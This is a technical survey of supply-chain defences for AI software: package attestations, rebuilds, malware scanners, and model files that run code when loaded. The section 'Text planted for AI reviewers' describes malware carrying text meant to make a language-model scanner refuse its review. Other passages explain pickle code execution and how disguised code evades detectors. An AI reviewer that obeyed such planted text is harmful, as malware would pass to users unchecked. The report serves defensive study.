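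In 12 reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, which came from five of the attacks. It did not flag the malicious LiteLLM or Telnyx releases, as neither package had attestations before March. LiteLLM then adopted attestations but did not attach them to every release, so the rule would have flagged 56 harmless LiteLLM releases within 90 days of the attack.

Santos-Grueiro calculates that 15 of the 17 flagged releases would also have passed if the attackers had used the access they already had to add evidence. For 13 of them, provenance from any repository, even the attacker's own, would have been enough, because pnpm checks that provenance exists but not which repository it comes from. The other two were the axios releases, where the attacker held the maintainer's account and could have registered a new Trusted Publisher.

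The two Ultralytics releases published with a stolen token would probably have been hard to disguise, because a PyPI publish attestation identifies the package's registered Trusted Publisher, and a token doesn't let a thief act as one. If so, a missing attestation is better evidence of tampering on PyPI than on npm, which helps AI projects because most of their dependencies come from PyPI.

The policy and a cooldown overlap. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 12 of the 17 flagged releases without any check of the evidence. The policy would have flagged the other five, which came from two JavaScript tools and stayed online for more than a day. The policy is a reasonable second check for a team that already has a cooldown, but a poor substitute for one.

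### Pinning the signer

Since a rule that asks only whether evidence exists is easy to satisfy, a stricter tool can remember who signed the last release and raise an alert when the signer changes. Santos-Grueiro calls this an identity pin. The full identity in a certificate has three parts, as in this example from the JavaScript library undici:

```
nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
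```

The identity names the repository, the workflow file and, after the `@`, the branch or tag. Pinning the full identity raised alerts on 125 of 165 packages with at least two signed releases (75.8%). Nearly all of these were false alarms, because many projects start their release workflow from a new tag for each version, which changes the last part of the identity. When Santos-Grueiro ignored the branch or tag, alerts fell to 13.9% of packages.

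The best setting differs between registries. About three-quarters of the PyPI packages in the sample signed only from tags, compared with 18% on npm. If a pin accepts any tag but still checks branch names, the share of PyPI packages with alerts falls from 83.7% to 14.0%. On npm it falls only from 67.1% to 48.1%.

Signer pins also miss unsigned releases, because they only compare one signer with another. None of the malicious releases in the 12 attacks was signed, so the signer pin flagged none of them. A pin helps only alongside a rule that refuses unsigned releases of the same package. A team can set up both by hand for a short list of important packages. The `pylock.toml` lockfile format can record a package's publisher, and GitHub's `gh attestation verify` command checks a file against a repository that the user names.

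### Which checks would have refused LiteLLM 1.107.0

The October attacker used LiteLLM's real pipeline, so most of these checks would have passed. LiteLLM had been signing its Docker images since version 1.83.0, and a team that checked the malicious images against LiteLLM's public key would have accepted them.

The container image's build record named the lookalike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`, as the source, according to Help Net Security. A program that compared this name exactly with `BerriAI/litellm` would have refused the image. A person might well have overlooked the hyphen, and a loose pattern such as `Berri.?AI/litellm` would have accepted it because `.?` permits one extra character.

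It is less clear what a check of the PyPI files would have found. Neither Help Net Security nor IT-Administrator mentions whether the seven wheels had attestations, and there are two possibilities:

- **The wheels had publish attestations.** These would almost certainly have identified the correct publisher. LiteLLM was using Trusted Publishing by then, and the attacker had altered the workflow inside the project's own release repository. The certificate describes the workflow that ran, whatever code that workflow fetched. PyPI's new warnings look for a changed repository or workflow, so they would probably have stayed silent too.
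- **The wheels had none.** A rule like pnpm's would then have refused them. But the same rule would have refused dozens of sound LiteLLM releases earlier in the year, and a team that used it would probably have exempted LiteLLM by October.

LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* explains that the project no longer stores a signing key and that every release published since 15 November 2026 has a Sigstore signature. The guide gives the exact identity to expect, the workflow `release.yml` on the `main` branch of `BerriAI/project-releaser`, and advises against using loose patterns to match it. A stolen key is no longer a risk for new images, but an attacker who could push a changed workflow to that branch, much as the October attacker did, would still get a signature with the expected identity.

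LiteLLM replaced its old signing key on 23 October, and the guide says to trust signatures from that key only on images published before version 1.107.0. A Kubernetes cluster can enforce signatures with the Sigstore Policy Controller, which refuses to start unsigned images. The controller accepts an image if its signature matches any listed key or identity, so a team that leaves an old key on the list keeps accepting whatever that key signs. Google's Binary Authorization can't check the new signatures, and Amazon's cloud doesn't check them when it deploys an image, so users of those services have to run the check in their own pipeline.

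### Rebuilding a package from source

An independent rebuild can sometimes reveal a hijacked pipeline, which a signature can't do. Someone else builds the package from the same source code and compares the result with the published file. If an attacker added code during the build or upload, the two will differ.

The difficulty is that PyPI doesn't know how each package was built. Developers build packages on their own machines or pipelines and upload the finished files. Debian, a Linux distribution that builds packages on its own servers, keeps a record of the source and tools. For PyPI and npm, the rebuilder has to work them out. Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that does this automatically from public information:

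1. It looks for the source commit. If there is an attestation, it takes the commit from that. Otherwise it looks for a Git tag that matches the version, then for a commit that mentions the version number around the time of the upload, and finally takes the last commit before the upload.
2. It works out the build tool and its dependencies from files such as `pyproject.toml`.
3. It installs those tools, sets the build's timestamp to match the original, and runs the standard build command, which for Python is `python -m build`.
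4. It compares the two files and reports the strictest level at which they are equal.

The October attack shows a weakness in the first step. If a wheel's record had pointed to `Berri-AI/litellm`, as the container's did, a program that followed it would have rebuilt the malware from the attacker's repository and reported a match. The program has to get the repository's name from a source the attacker cannot edit, such as a list the security team keeps.

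Solarin and colleagues use three levels of equality:

| Level | What must match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-identical | Every byte of the package file | Nothing |
| Content-identical | The list of files and the contents of each | Timestamps, file order, compression and permissions in the archive |
| Code-identical | Everything except a fixed list of descriptive files and fields | Documentation, and generated files such as `RECORD`, `METADATA` and `_version.py` |

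A match at the code-identical level can miss tampering because it ignores differences in `METADATA` and `_version.py`. `METADATA` lists a wheel's dependencies, and `_version.py` is ordinary Python that can run when a program imports the package. An attacker who knew that a checker skipped these files could add a malicious dependency to the first or hide code in the second. Solarin and colleagues say that a match at this level doesn't prove that the ignored differences are harmless. Both files are short enough for an auditor to read.

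A fourth level is also conceivable, at which the code differs but behaves the same. The researchers left it out because no analysis can reliably establish equivalent behavior for arbitrary software.

### How often a rebuild matches

Solarin and colleagues ran their program on the latest releases of 34,005 packages from four registries. Of the completed rebuilds of packages without attestations, 53 to 87% matched at one of the three levels. Many rebuilds never finished, so the share of packages the program could verify was lower. The last column below is the product of the other two.

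| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Packages verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The most common reason a rebuild didn't finish was that the program couldn't find the source commit. Rust packages do well partly because each contains a file that records its commit. The table leaves out the 15 to 42% of packages in each registry that had no valid link to a public repository. However, a more thorough rebuilder would verify more packages, so the researchers describe their rates as lower bounds.

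Packages with attestations matched far more often than those without, but the attestations themselves account for little of the difference. On PyPI, the gap was 39.9 percentage points even when the program ignored the attestations and searched for the commit as usual, and using them added only 3.6 points. Projects that adopt attestations also tend to have tidy, automated builds.

The mismatches mostly had ordinary causes. The researchers examined 134 packages and identified 185 causes, with help from a coding agent that tested each suspected cause with a corrected rebuild. In 47 cases, the rebuild used a different version of a build tool or dependency. For instance, the Python package tidesurf was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which turns Python code into C, but the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generates slightly different C. In another 38 cases the release pipeline had changed the source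 code before building, and in 28 it had added generated files.

An attestation can be inexact when the publishing workflow changes the source. Some workflows update the version number, commit that change and then publish, but the attestation records the commit that started the workflow. An auditor who checks that commit may be reading slightly different code from what went into the package.

Solarin and colleagues reran the projects' own release workflows for 210 packages, and this improved the result for five. Workflows depend on too much outside the repository, and rerunning a compromised workflow would repeat the compromise anyway.

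A failed match is therefore weak evidence of tampering. About a third of the completed PyPI rebuilds in the table failed to match, and few of those packages are likely to be malicious. A failure is more informative when the package's earlier releases matched. If ten releases in a row matched and the eleventh doesn't, someone should look at what differs before anyone installs it.

### Google's OSS Rebuild

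An AI company doesn't have to run all the rebuilds itself. Google's OSS Rebuild rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and crates.io and publishes its own attestations for those that match the published version. Google signs these attestations outside the project's pipeline, so an attacker who controls that pipeline can't produce them. Google's staff step in when the automatic process can't work out how to build a package.

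Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own program on 600 packages. Their program verified 331 (55%) and OSS Rebuild verified 158 (26%). The results for Python were less one-sided than the totals:

| PyPI packages (100 in each group) | Their program | OSS Rebuild | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already covered by OSS Rebuild | 66 | 26 | 30 |
| Popular, but not covered | 23 | 25 | 71 |

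The first row probably understates what OSS Rebuild can do. It already tracks those 100 packages, so a success rate of 26% suggests that the researchers' copy lacked some of what Google's has, and they acknowledge that it may have needed more configuration. The second row matters more to an auditor because neither tool could verify 71 of 100 popular Python packages.

### Why compiled machine-learning packages are hard

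Compiled code, which is common in AI software, is one likely reason that two builds of the same package differ. A pure Python wheel is mostly copies of source files, so two builds easily come out the same. Libraries such as PyTorch do their arithmetic in C++ and in code for Nvidia's chips, which a compiler must first translate into machine instructions. The output depends on the compiler's exact version, its settings and the operating system. Solarin and colleagues found that PyPI wheels with compiled parts matched far less often than pure Python ones, and that no general clean-up of the files could remove the differences.

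Large AI packages are even harder to check by rebuilding. Their wheels bundle libraries that each have their own build, and they come in versions for several operating systems, Python releases and CUDA versions. Each of those wheels needs its own rebuild, some on expensive hardware. An auditor also learns very little from finding that a compiled file differs from the rebuilt one, because a compiler update and a planted backdoor both change the machine code.

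An auditor can still check the parts of a package separately. The Python files in a compiled wheel should match the repository even if the machine code doesn't. The auditor can match some of the bundled libraries by hash with files from Linux distributions, as PyXSieve does. For the remaining compiled files, the auditor can either trust the project's attestation or build the library in-house from a reviewed commit. Building in-house is slow for a library the size of PyTorch, but a company that trains models worth protecting may already do it for performance.

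The October LiteLLM release had separate wheels for each operating system. Such releases usually have compiled parts, so a rebuild might not have matched byte for byte even without tampering. But the malware arrived in three extra files, and comparing the release's file list with that of a build from the official source would have been enough to find them.

### Comparing a wheel with its repository

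The March releases were easier still to expose, and nobody would have had to rebuild anything. A wheel is a zip archive, and unpacking it runs nothing. Suppose the wheel is in the current directory and the folder `source` holds a copy of LiteLLM's repository:

```
unzip -q litellm-1.82.8*.whl -d wheel
ls -A wheel
diff -rq wheel/litellm source/litellm
```

`diff` would have reported that `proxy_server.py` differed from the repository's copy. Opening the file would have revealed a long block of text that the attackers had encoded twice, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). `ls` would have listed `litellm_init.pth`, the startup hook in 1.82.8. `diff` alone would have missed the hook because it compares only the package's own folder, and Python reads `.pth` files only outside that folder.

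GitHub had no release for either version, so the auditor would have had to decide which commit to compare with. The last commit before the upload is a fair choice, though it may bring in a few unrelated differences. The missing releases were themselves a warning, because LiteLLM normally publishes to both GitHub and PyPI. A script that checks for a matching Git tag before accepting a new version would have rejected both files without unpacking them.

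This comparison also produces false alarms, for the same reasons that rebuilds fail to match. Limiting it to files that can run, such as `.py`, `.pth` and compiled libraries, removes most harmless differences. Comparing a wheel with the previous release's wheel is a good supplement because the two usually went through the same build process. It also works for projects whose repository is missing or private.

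LiteLLM says it audited its earlier releases after the March attack and published SHA-256 checksums for the ones it verified. A team with old copies of LiteLLM in a private mirror could check them against that list using `pip hash`. Few projects publish such a list, and this one came three days after the attack.

Rebuilding a package or comparing it with its source can't find malware that is in the repository itself. If an attacker persuades a maintainer to accept a malicious change, or controls the maintainer's GitHub account, the resulting package will match its source.

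## Scanning package code for malware

Finding malware in source code requires reading or running the code and judging what it does. No company can do this by hand for hundreds of dependencies at every update, so scanners do most of the checking. They find a lot of malware, but they also flag harmless packages, and on a public registry harmless releases outnumber malicious ones by several hundred to one.

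### What a scanner examines

Scanners draw on six kinds of evidence. None of them is proof, because harmless packages do similar things.

| Evidence | What looks suspicious | Harmless code that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | A name one letter away from a popular package, an empty description | A new developer's first package |
| Source patterns | Encoded text that the program decodes and runs | An image stored as encoded text |
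| Secrets joined to the network | Code that reads a key and sends it to an outside address | A client library that sends a user's key to the service it belongs to |
| Install scripts | Commands that run during installation | A script that compiles C code |
| Startup files | A new `.pth` file or `sitecustomize.py` | A tool that measures test coverage |
| Behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) | Unexpected connections, or reads of credential files | A library that downloads model weights on first use |

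LiteLLM itself fits the third row, because its purpose is to read keys and send them to model providers.

In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, researchers read 370 malicious Python packages and labelled 2,962 signs of malice in their code. The most common were instructions that hide error messages (384), shell commands (244) and text encoded to disguise its content (226). Malicious lines made up 7.1% of the code, and a typical sign was about two lines long. A scanner therefore has to find a few lines that would look ordinary in another program.

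### One harmless line through each kind of detector

Many older Python packages keep their version number in a separate file, and `setup.py` loads it with a line like this:

```
exec(open("version.py").read())
```

Some packages use `exec` to run a file that comes with them, usually just to set the version. Malware uses `exec` in the same way to run hidden code.

A rule-based scanner searches for fixed patterns. GuardDog, an open-source scanner, has rules for code that runs other code, so it may raise an alert on this line. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo et al.) reports that 58% of GuardDog's errors on PyPI packages were alerts of this kind on legitimate code. More careful rules use taint analysis, which follows data through the program, and raise an alert only if, for example, a password reaches a network call. This line sends no data, so such a rule would not raise an alert.

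A learned detector turns a package into numbers and compares them with those of known malicious and harmless packages. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) counts uses of 215 sensitive functions, certain sequences of them, unusual strings, file types and more. The version line adds one to each of the counts for `exec`, `open`, `read` and code-execution behaviours. A program called XGBoost then adds up the results of many small decision trees to give a score, and the detector raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. One such line in an otherwise ordinary package probably won't trigger an alert.

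PyGuard, Guo and colleagues' detector, combines patterns with a language model. The model first rewrites the code as a list of actions, here roughly "read a file, run Python code". PyGuard compares the list with patterns from malicious packages and from harmless ones that other scanners had wrongly flagged. If the comparison is inconclusive, PyGuard gives the model similar examples of both kinds and asks it to decide. Here the model should detect that the code comes from the package's own file, not from the internet.

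A language model can also get this wrong. *CHASE* describes a team of language-model agents that raised two false alarms among 2,475 harmless packages, both because they mistook insecure code for malicious code. In the example its developers give, the agents flagged a `setup.py` that loads its version in this way. They could not open `version.py`, which was outside the set of files they read, and treated the unseen code as a threat.

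A sandbox would record that Python read one file and made no network connection. It gives the right answer here, but it records only what the package does during the test.

### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 91,949 releases that developers uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. Of these, 216 were malicious, or about one in 426. The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on this base rate:

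```
real share = (recall × p) / (recall × p + FPR × (1 − p))
```

Here `p` is the share of releases that are malicious, recall is the share of malicious releases the detector finds, and FPR is its false-positive rate. If `p` is 0.235%, recall is 83% and FPR is 1%, only 16% of alerts are for malicious releases. The measured share was 19% because the measured FPR was slightly below its 1% limit.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Malicious releases found, of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | False alarms per day | Real share of alerts |
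|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 21 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 247 | 2% |

At the 0.1% setting, the detector found 2.48 malicious releases a day but missed 124 of the 216. Raising the setting to 1% found 88 more and added 700 false alarms, about eight for each extra find. Raising it again to 10% found only 16 more, with over 500 false alarms for each.

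These numbers matter to PyPI because its maintainers have little time to check alerts. An earlier interview study, cited by Montaruli and colleagues, found that they have about 20 minutes a week for this work and about a minute per alert. PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues calculate that their 0.1% setting needs 15 minutes a week, but this counts only the false alarms. Checking the real ones too brings the total to about 33 minutes. The 1% setting would need three hours.

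### The enterprise trial

A company watches far fewer releases, so it can accept a higher false alarm rate. Montaruli and colleagues took 584 Python dependencies from a large software company's products and collected their 1,596 releases over the same 37 days. At the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. It raised two in total at the 1% setting and none at the 0.1% setting.

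The trial couldn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch, because none of the company's dependencies was attacked. The researchers chose the 10% setting because it found 91% of the malware on PyPI. Most of that malware consisted of new packages written to do harm, whereas companies mainly worry about hijacked releases of libraries they already use. The harmless PyPI examples that the researchers added to the detector's training data were well-established packages, so the detector may well classify a hijacked version of one as harmless. Counts also change very little when an attacker adds three files to a library with thousands.

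The 1% setting looks like the better choice for most companies. It would produce about 20 false alarms a year, compared with about 450 at the 10% setting. On the PyPI releases, it found 83% of the malware, and the 10% setting found 91%. An engineer who has checked 450 harmless releases may not read the next one carefully.

### Eleven npm detectors on the same data

The widest comparison, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 tools for JavaScript packages, in 16 variants, on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table below shows the extremes and a few tools between them. Precision is the share of alerts that flag actual malware, and F1 is an average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low.

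| Tool | How it decides | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model that compares code with known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| GuardDog | Rules with taint analysis | 97.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| SAP, decision-tree version | Learned from 102 malicious samples | 99.9% | 65.6% | 79.2% |
| Packj, sandbox version | Runs the package and records its actions | 56.8% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
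| Packj, static version | Flags sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% | 66.7% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow queries | 99.8% | 46.1% | 63.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model that questions its own findings | 98.2% | 44.4% | 61.2% |

Static Packj detects nearly all malware because it flags nearly every package, including about 86% of the harmless ones. GENIE is too selective. For example, one of its data-theft queries matches only when at least three pieces of system information flow to the same web request, so it misses malware that steals one or two.

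IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher than SocketAI's, although both ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its earlier findings, which often led it to reject correct ones. IntelGuard first looks up similar malware in a collection built from more than 8,000 threat reports. The researchers had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so Socket's commercial service may do better. Newer language models would probably do better too.

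GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, the Packj sandbox 17.9 and SocketAI 146. The researchers recommend running GuardDog on everything and using a language model only on the packages it flags. This saves money, but the language model never checks the malware that GuardDog misses. In their results, requiring GuardDog and IntelGuard to agree gives 99.5% precision but only 86.3% recall, while accepting an alert from either gives 97.4% recall.

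### PyGuard and CHASE

For Python, the best published scores come from two systems that use language models. To build one of them, PyGuard, Guo and colleagues ran four existing scanners on 18,137 PyPI packages, collected the real malware along with the harmless code the scanners had wrongly flagged, and extracted 304 patterns. In one malicious pattern, the code opens a connection to another machine and redirects the program's input and output through it, which gives the attacker a remote command line.

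On 4,757 packages held back for testing, PyGuard reached 99.5% accuracy, with two false alarms and 19 misses. On 2,098 newer packages its recall was 94.1%, with five false alarms among 1,001 harmless packages. It cost $0.023 per package, or about $57 a day for a stream the size of the one Montaruli and colleagues collected. The patterns seem to matter more than the size of the model, since GPT-4.1 alone reached 96.7% accuracy on the main test, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 99.5% with the patterns.

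CHASE works more like a human analyst, with a supervising agent that plans the investigation, one helper that decodes hidden text, and another that looks up web addresses. On a package called libstrreplacecpu, the first helper decoded a Windows command that downloaded a file from Dropbox, and the second found that seven security companies had already flagged the Dropbox address. The developers tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. It found 98.4% of the malicious ones on the first attempt. The analyses of the other eight ran out of time but succeeded when the developers reran them.

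The median analysis took 4.5 minutes, and one server ran ten at once. At that pace, checking every PyPI release would take the server about 19 hours a day.

All these tests contain far more malware than a registry does. Applying each detector's measured rates to the 91,949 PyPI releases gives a better idea of the workload:

| Detector | Precision in its own test | Harmless packages wrongly flagged | Estimated real / false alerts in 37 days | Estimated precision |
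|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 99.6% | 2 of 2,475 | 213 / 74 | 74% |
| PyGuard, newer packages | 99.4% | 5 of 1,001 | 203 / 458 | 31% |
| IntelGuard, npm | 98.2% | 108 of 7,288 | 203 / 1,359 | 13% |

The estimates are rough. IntelGuard's harmless packages were popular ones, which tend to cause more false alarms. CHASE's rate is based on only two errors, so the true rate could easily be three times as high. Still, a precision above 98% in a balanced test is a poor guide to what share of alerts will be real in use.

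Guo and colleagues also ran PyGuard on live PyPI uploads for three months in 2024. It flagged 233 of 8,249 new packages, and PyPI confirmed and removed 219 of them. This is strong evidence that most of its alerts are worth reading, but nobody knows how much malware it missed. The 8,249 packages were probably only part of what developers uploaded, since PyPI now receives 700 to 800 new projects a day.

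### Why scores fall in practice

Attackers often publish the same code under many names. If researchers split a malware collection at random, copies of the same malware end up in both the training and test sets, so part of the detector's score comes from recognising code it has already seen. The CHASE agents had a similar advantage because they could look up web addresses from malware that others had already reported, but no such reports would exist on the first day of an attack.

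**Changing malware.** Montaruli and colleagues' detector found 95% of the malware in an older collection but only 69% in live uploads, with the same 1% limit on false alarms. Adding recent uploads to the training data raised recall on a later batch from 71% to 83%. On npm, the decision-tree version of SAP fell from 87% for malware published in 2021 to 39% for malware published in 2023. Guo and colleagues found that npm malware had become simpler, which made it harder to tell from ordinary code. The average malicious package used 12.5 sensitive function calls in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023.

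Detection rules also become less effective over time unless someone maintains them. GuardDog's recall on PyPI was 94% in PyGuard's main test but 68% on the newer packages. On npm, its recall dipped and then recovered to 91% as its developers updated the rules.

**Disguise.** Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages to change how the code looked but not what it did, for instance by splitting strings or calling functions under other names. Recall fell from 95% to 24%. Training on disguised examples brought it back to 87%, but only against the kinds of disguise the researchers had thought of. Most of the npm malware (80%) used no evasion, which the npm researchers attribute to the absence of scanning before publication. Attackers would have more reason to disguise their code if registries began to block packages automatically, so today's scores probably overstate how well scanners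 would then perform.

A scanner misses malware in files it doesn't read. CHASE reads `setup.py`, `__init__.py` and the Python files that `__init__.py` imports. Its developers cite a study in which 87.6% of malicious packages ran their code from `setup.py` or `__init__.py`. But Montaruli and colleagues' detector found 92 malicious releases at its 0.1% setting, and only 54 of them had their code in those two files. LiteLLM's October malware was in startup files that none of the package's own code imported, so CHASE would not have read it.

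Compiled extensions are a larger gap for AI software, because a scanner that reads Python source can't analyse machine code and packages such as PyTorch contain a lot of it. Five of PyGuard's 19 misses had their payload in non-Python files. On npm, 21% of the malicious packages had no malicious JavaScript, only a malicious command in the file that describes the package.

**Code downloaded after installation.** A package can contain only a short downloader that fetches the harmful code after installation. Six more of the malicious packages that PyGuard missed installed code from remote repositories. CHASE can follow a link and read what is there, but an attacker can leave the address empty until later. The October LiteLLM backdoor relied on such an address, so a sandbox test on the day of the release would have recorded its request to GitHub but no second payload. The request is still a clue,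 and a company that monitors programs after installation may catch the payload when it arrives.

### Text planted for AI reviewers

Language models bring a new weakness, because they may respond to text inside the package they are scanning. The Hades malware carried text meant to make an AI reviewer refuse to analyse it. Models refuse to discuss some subjects in any context, so a passage on one of them can end a review before the model reaches the malicious code. This is especially dangerous if the scanning program records a refusal as "nothing found".

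This trick doesn't work on static rules. A rule that looks for decoded text passed to `exec` matches the code regardless of nearby comments, which Python parsers discard anyway. Rule writers can also search for the planted text itself, since few harmless libraries contain passages addressed to an AI reviewer.

Language-model scanners can limit the damage from planted instructions by reading less code. PyGuard extracts only the code around sensitive functions, although text in a variable next to such a function could still get through. A safe pipeline should also treat a refusal, a timeout or a garbled answer as an alert and pass the package to a person. The CHASE developers list tests against deliberate evasion as future work, so their 98.4% figure doesn't cover packages written to fool the scanner.

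### From detection to quarantine

TecnoAndroid reports that security companies detected the October LiteLLM release in six minutes. This is plausible, because a rule for new startup files takes seconds to run, but it is hard to verify, because the article doesn't name the companies. Vendors' own figures, such as Sonatype's "within seconds" for March, also deserve some caution. The best-documented time is 23 minutes, from the upload of version 1.82.8 in March to its detection by the Open Source Security Foundation's scanner.

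Faster detection would not have helped most users in October. The Vanguard USA reports 49,000 downloads over 101 minutes. If the six-minute detection figure is right and downloads came at a steady rate, about 46,000 of them came after somebody had found the malware. A scanner that blocks a release protects only its own customers until PyPI acts.

PyPI depends on outside researchers for most of its malware scanning. Some regularly scan new uploads and report malware through a dedicated channel. Anyone else can use the "Report project as malware" function, which PyPI added in 2024. PyPI gives more weight to reports from trusted reporters, who have a good record, and once the reports on a project carry enough weight, PyPI quarantines it without waiting for staff. PyPI did not give the threshold in its incident report. Some threshold is necessary because otherwise anyone could take a popular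 package offline by reporting it.

In March, PyPI's automatic system quarantined telnyx 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, while PyPI's staff quarantined LiteLLM after 1 hour 12 minutes. Telnyx may have taken longer to collect enough reports. A company whose scanner finds malware should therefore report it to PyPI at once, even if its own machines are safe.

### Scanning whole releases or only the changes

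A registry has to scan whole packages, because most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project with no earlier version. A company mostly installs updates to packages it already has, so it can scan just the changes. This leaves the scanner much less code to check, and the new code is no longer hidden among the old.

The October release shows how much this helps. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the release's source distribution with the project's public code and found five edited files. Four of the edits added a harmless line that was also in earlier, clean releases. The fifth added `data = "cook"` to the build settings, telling the build tool to copy a folder named `cook` into the wheel.

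The source distribution did not contain that folder, so a scanner that read only it would have found one odd setting and no malware. Companies should therefore scan the file they install. The wheel's file list included all three added files: `cook.pth` (12 bytes), `cook.py` (22,252 bytes) and `sitecustomize.py` (25,509 bytes).

Suppose an auditor has downloaded the wheels for the old and new versions without installing them. These commands list the files that exist only in the new one:

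```
unzip -Z1 old.whl | sort > old.txt
unzip -Z1 new.whl | sort > new.txt
comm -13 old.txt new.txt
```

The list will include some ordinary new files, as well as the package's metadata, because the metadata folder's name changes with each version. Any new `.pth` file or `sitecustomize.py` is worth checking before anyone installs the release. The commands miss changes to existing files, such as the code that attackers hid in LiteLLM's `proxy_server.py` in March, so a scanner should also read every file whose contents changed.

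Scanning only the changes between versions can miss malware. A backdoor already in the old version does not appear among the changes. Malicious changes are harder to find when a large release changes hundreds of files, or in a compiled library, which usually differs after every build. An attacker can also spread malicious code over several releases or put it in a new dependency. Eight of PyGuard's 19 misses were packages whose only malicious code was in a dependency. A scan of the changes would show the new dependency, which the auditor should then scan in full because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

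The October case makes this approach's detection rate seem more certain than it is. Guo and colleagues list two npm tools that compare code in this way, LastJSMile and diff-CodeQL, but neither was publicly available, so their comparison of tools has no scores for them. A company is safest if it scans a package in full when it first adopts it, scans the changes at each update, and repeats the full scan when the rules improve.

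## Model files that run code when loaded

Most package scanners read Python source code, so they can miss code inside a model file. Some model files run code as soon as a program loads them, and others come with Python scripts that the loading library runs. A team that downloads a model by name is therefore installing third-party software, and as with any package, the next version may be malicious.

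In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. In the recurring patterns of code around those names, they found no check of who had published the model. The scanners behind such databases also flag harmless files, so the 22.1% is better read as a measure of developers' carelessness than of how widely malicious models have spread.

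### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch's traditional model files are zip archives with a pickle inside. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Python runs them in a small interpreter called the pickle machine, which keeps a stack of values. Instructions add values to the top of the stack or remove them from it.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, illustrate this with a toy library whose `Tensor` class reads its weights from a separate file. The class has a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function called `read_weights_to_tensor` and the file name to call it with. When someone saves a `Tensor`, Python writes the function's name and the file name into the pickle. Loading works like this:

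1. An import instruction looks up `read_weights_to_tensor` by name and puts it on the stack.
2. The next instruction puts the file name on top of it.
3. A `REDUCE` instruction takes both off the stack, calls the function with the file name, and puts the result back.
4. A `STOP` instruction returns whatever is on top, here the finished tensor.

Ordinary pickle loading doesn't restrict which function step 1 looks up, so an attacker can name Python's function for running shell commands and supply a command as the argument. The command runs in step 3, before the program receives the model, so any check the program makes on the model comes too late.

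Attackers have also put such files inside packages. On 19 May 2025 someone uploaded three packages to PyPI, including `ai-labs-snippets-sdk`, that posed as a developer kit for Alibaba's AI services. According to the security company ReversingLabs, two of them hid an information stealer in a PyTorch model, which the package's `__init__.py` loaded. A scanner that read only the Python code would have found only a script loading a model, which is normal for an AI package. The stealer took the user's name, the machine's network address, the name of the user's organisation and the contents of `.gitconfig`, the settings file of the version-control program Git. This is closer to reconnaissance than to the wholesale theft of keys in the LiteLLM attacks. The packages were online for less than 24 hours and had about 1,600 downloads, so a one-day cooldown would have kept them out.

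### How common pickle still is

Pickle is becoming less common in new models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025.

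The two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier count included repositories of any age and identified pickle by file extension, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories and checked doubtful files. Old models that people still download probably account for much of the gap. The 9.3% figure understates how likely an AI company is to encounter pickle when it uses an older speech or image model.

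### Python code that comes with the model

Loading a model can also run code without using pickle. The transformers library contains code for common model designs, but developers of a new design may need to add their own Python files to the model's repository. If a user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, transformers downloads files such as `modeling_*.py` and runs them with the user's permissions.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). An attacker can copy a well-known model, alter its code and publish it as an improved version, or hijack the original publisher's account. The model scanners that Hugging Face uses do little to detect malicious code of this kind. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including PickleScan and the antivirus program ClamAV, and none flagged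 anything in the code that runs on loading, because these tools mainly inspect the saved model files.

The `trust_remote_code` flag is off by default, but another library can turn it on. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, found that NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building language models, had `trust_remote_code=True` written into several of its import functions. Anyone who imported a Hugging Face model through these functions ran the model's code without a warning. An auditor should therefore search both the company's own code and its installed libraries for this setting.

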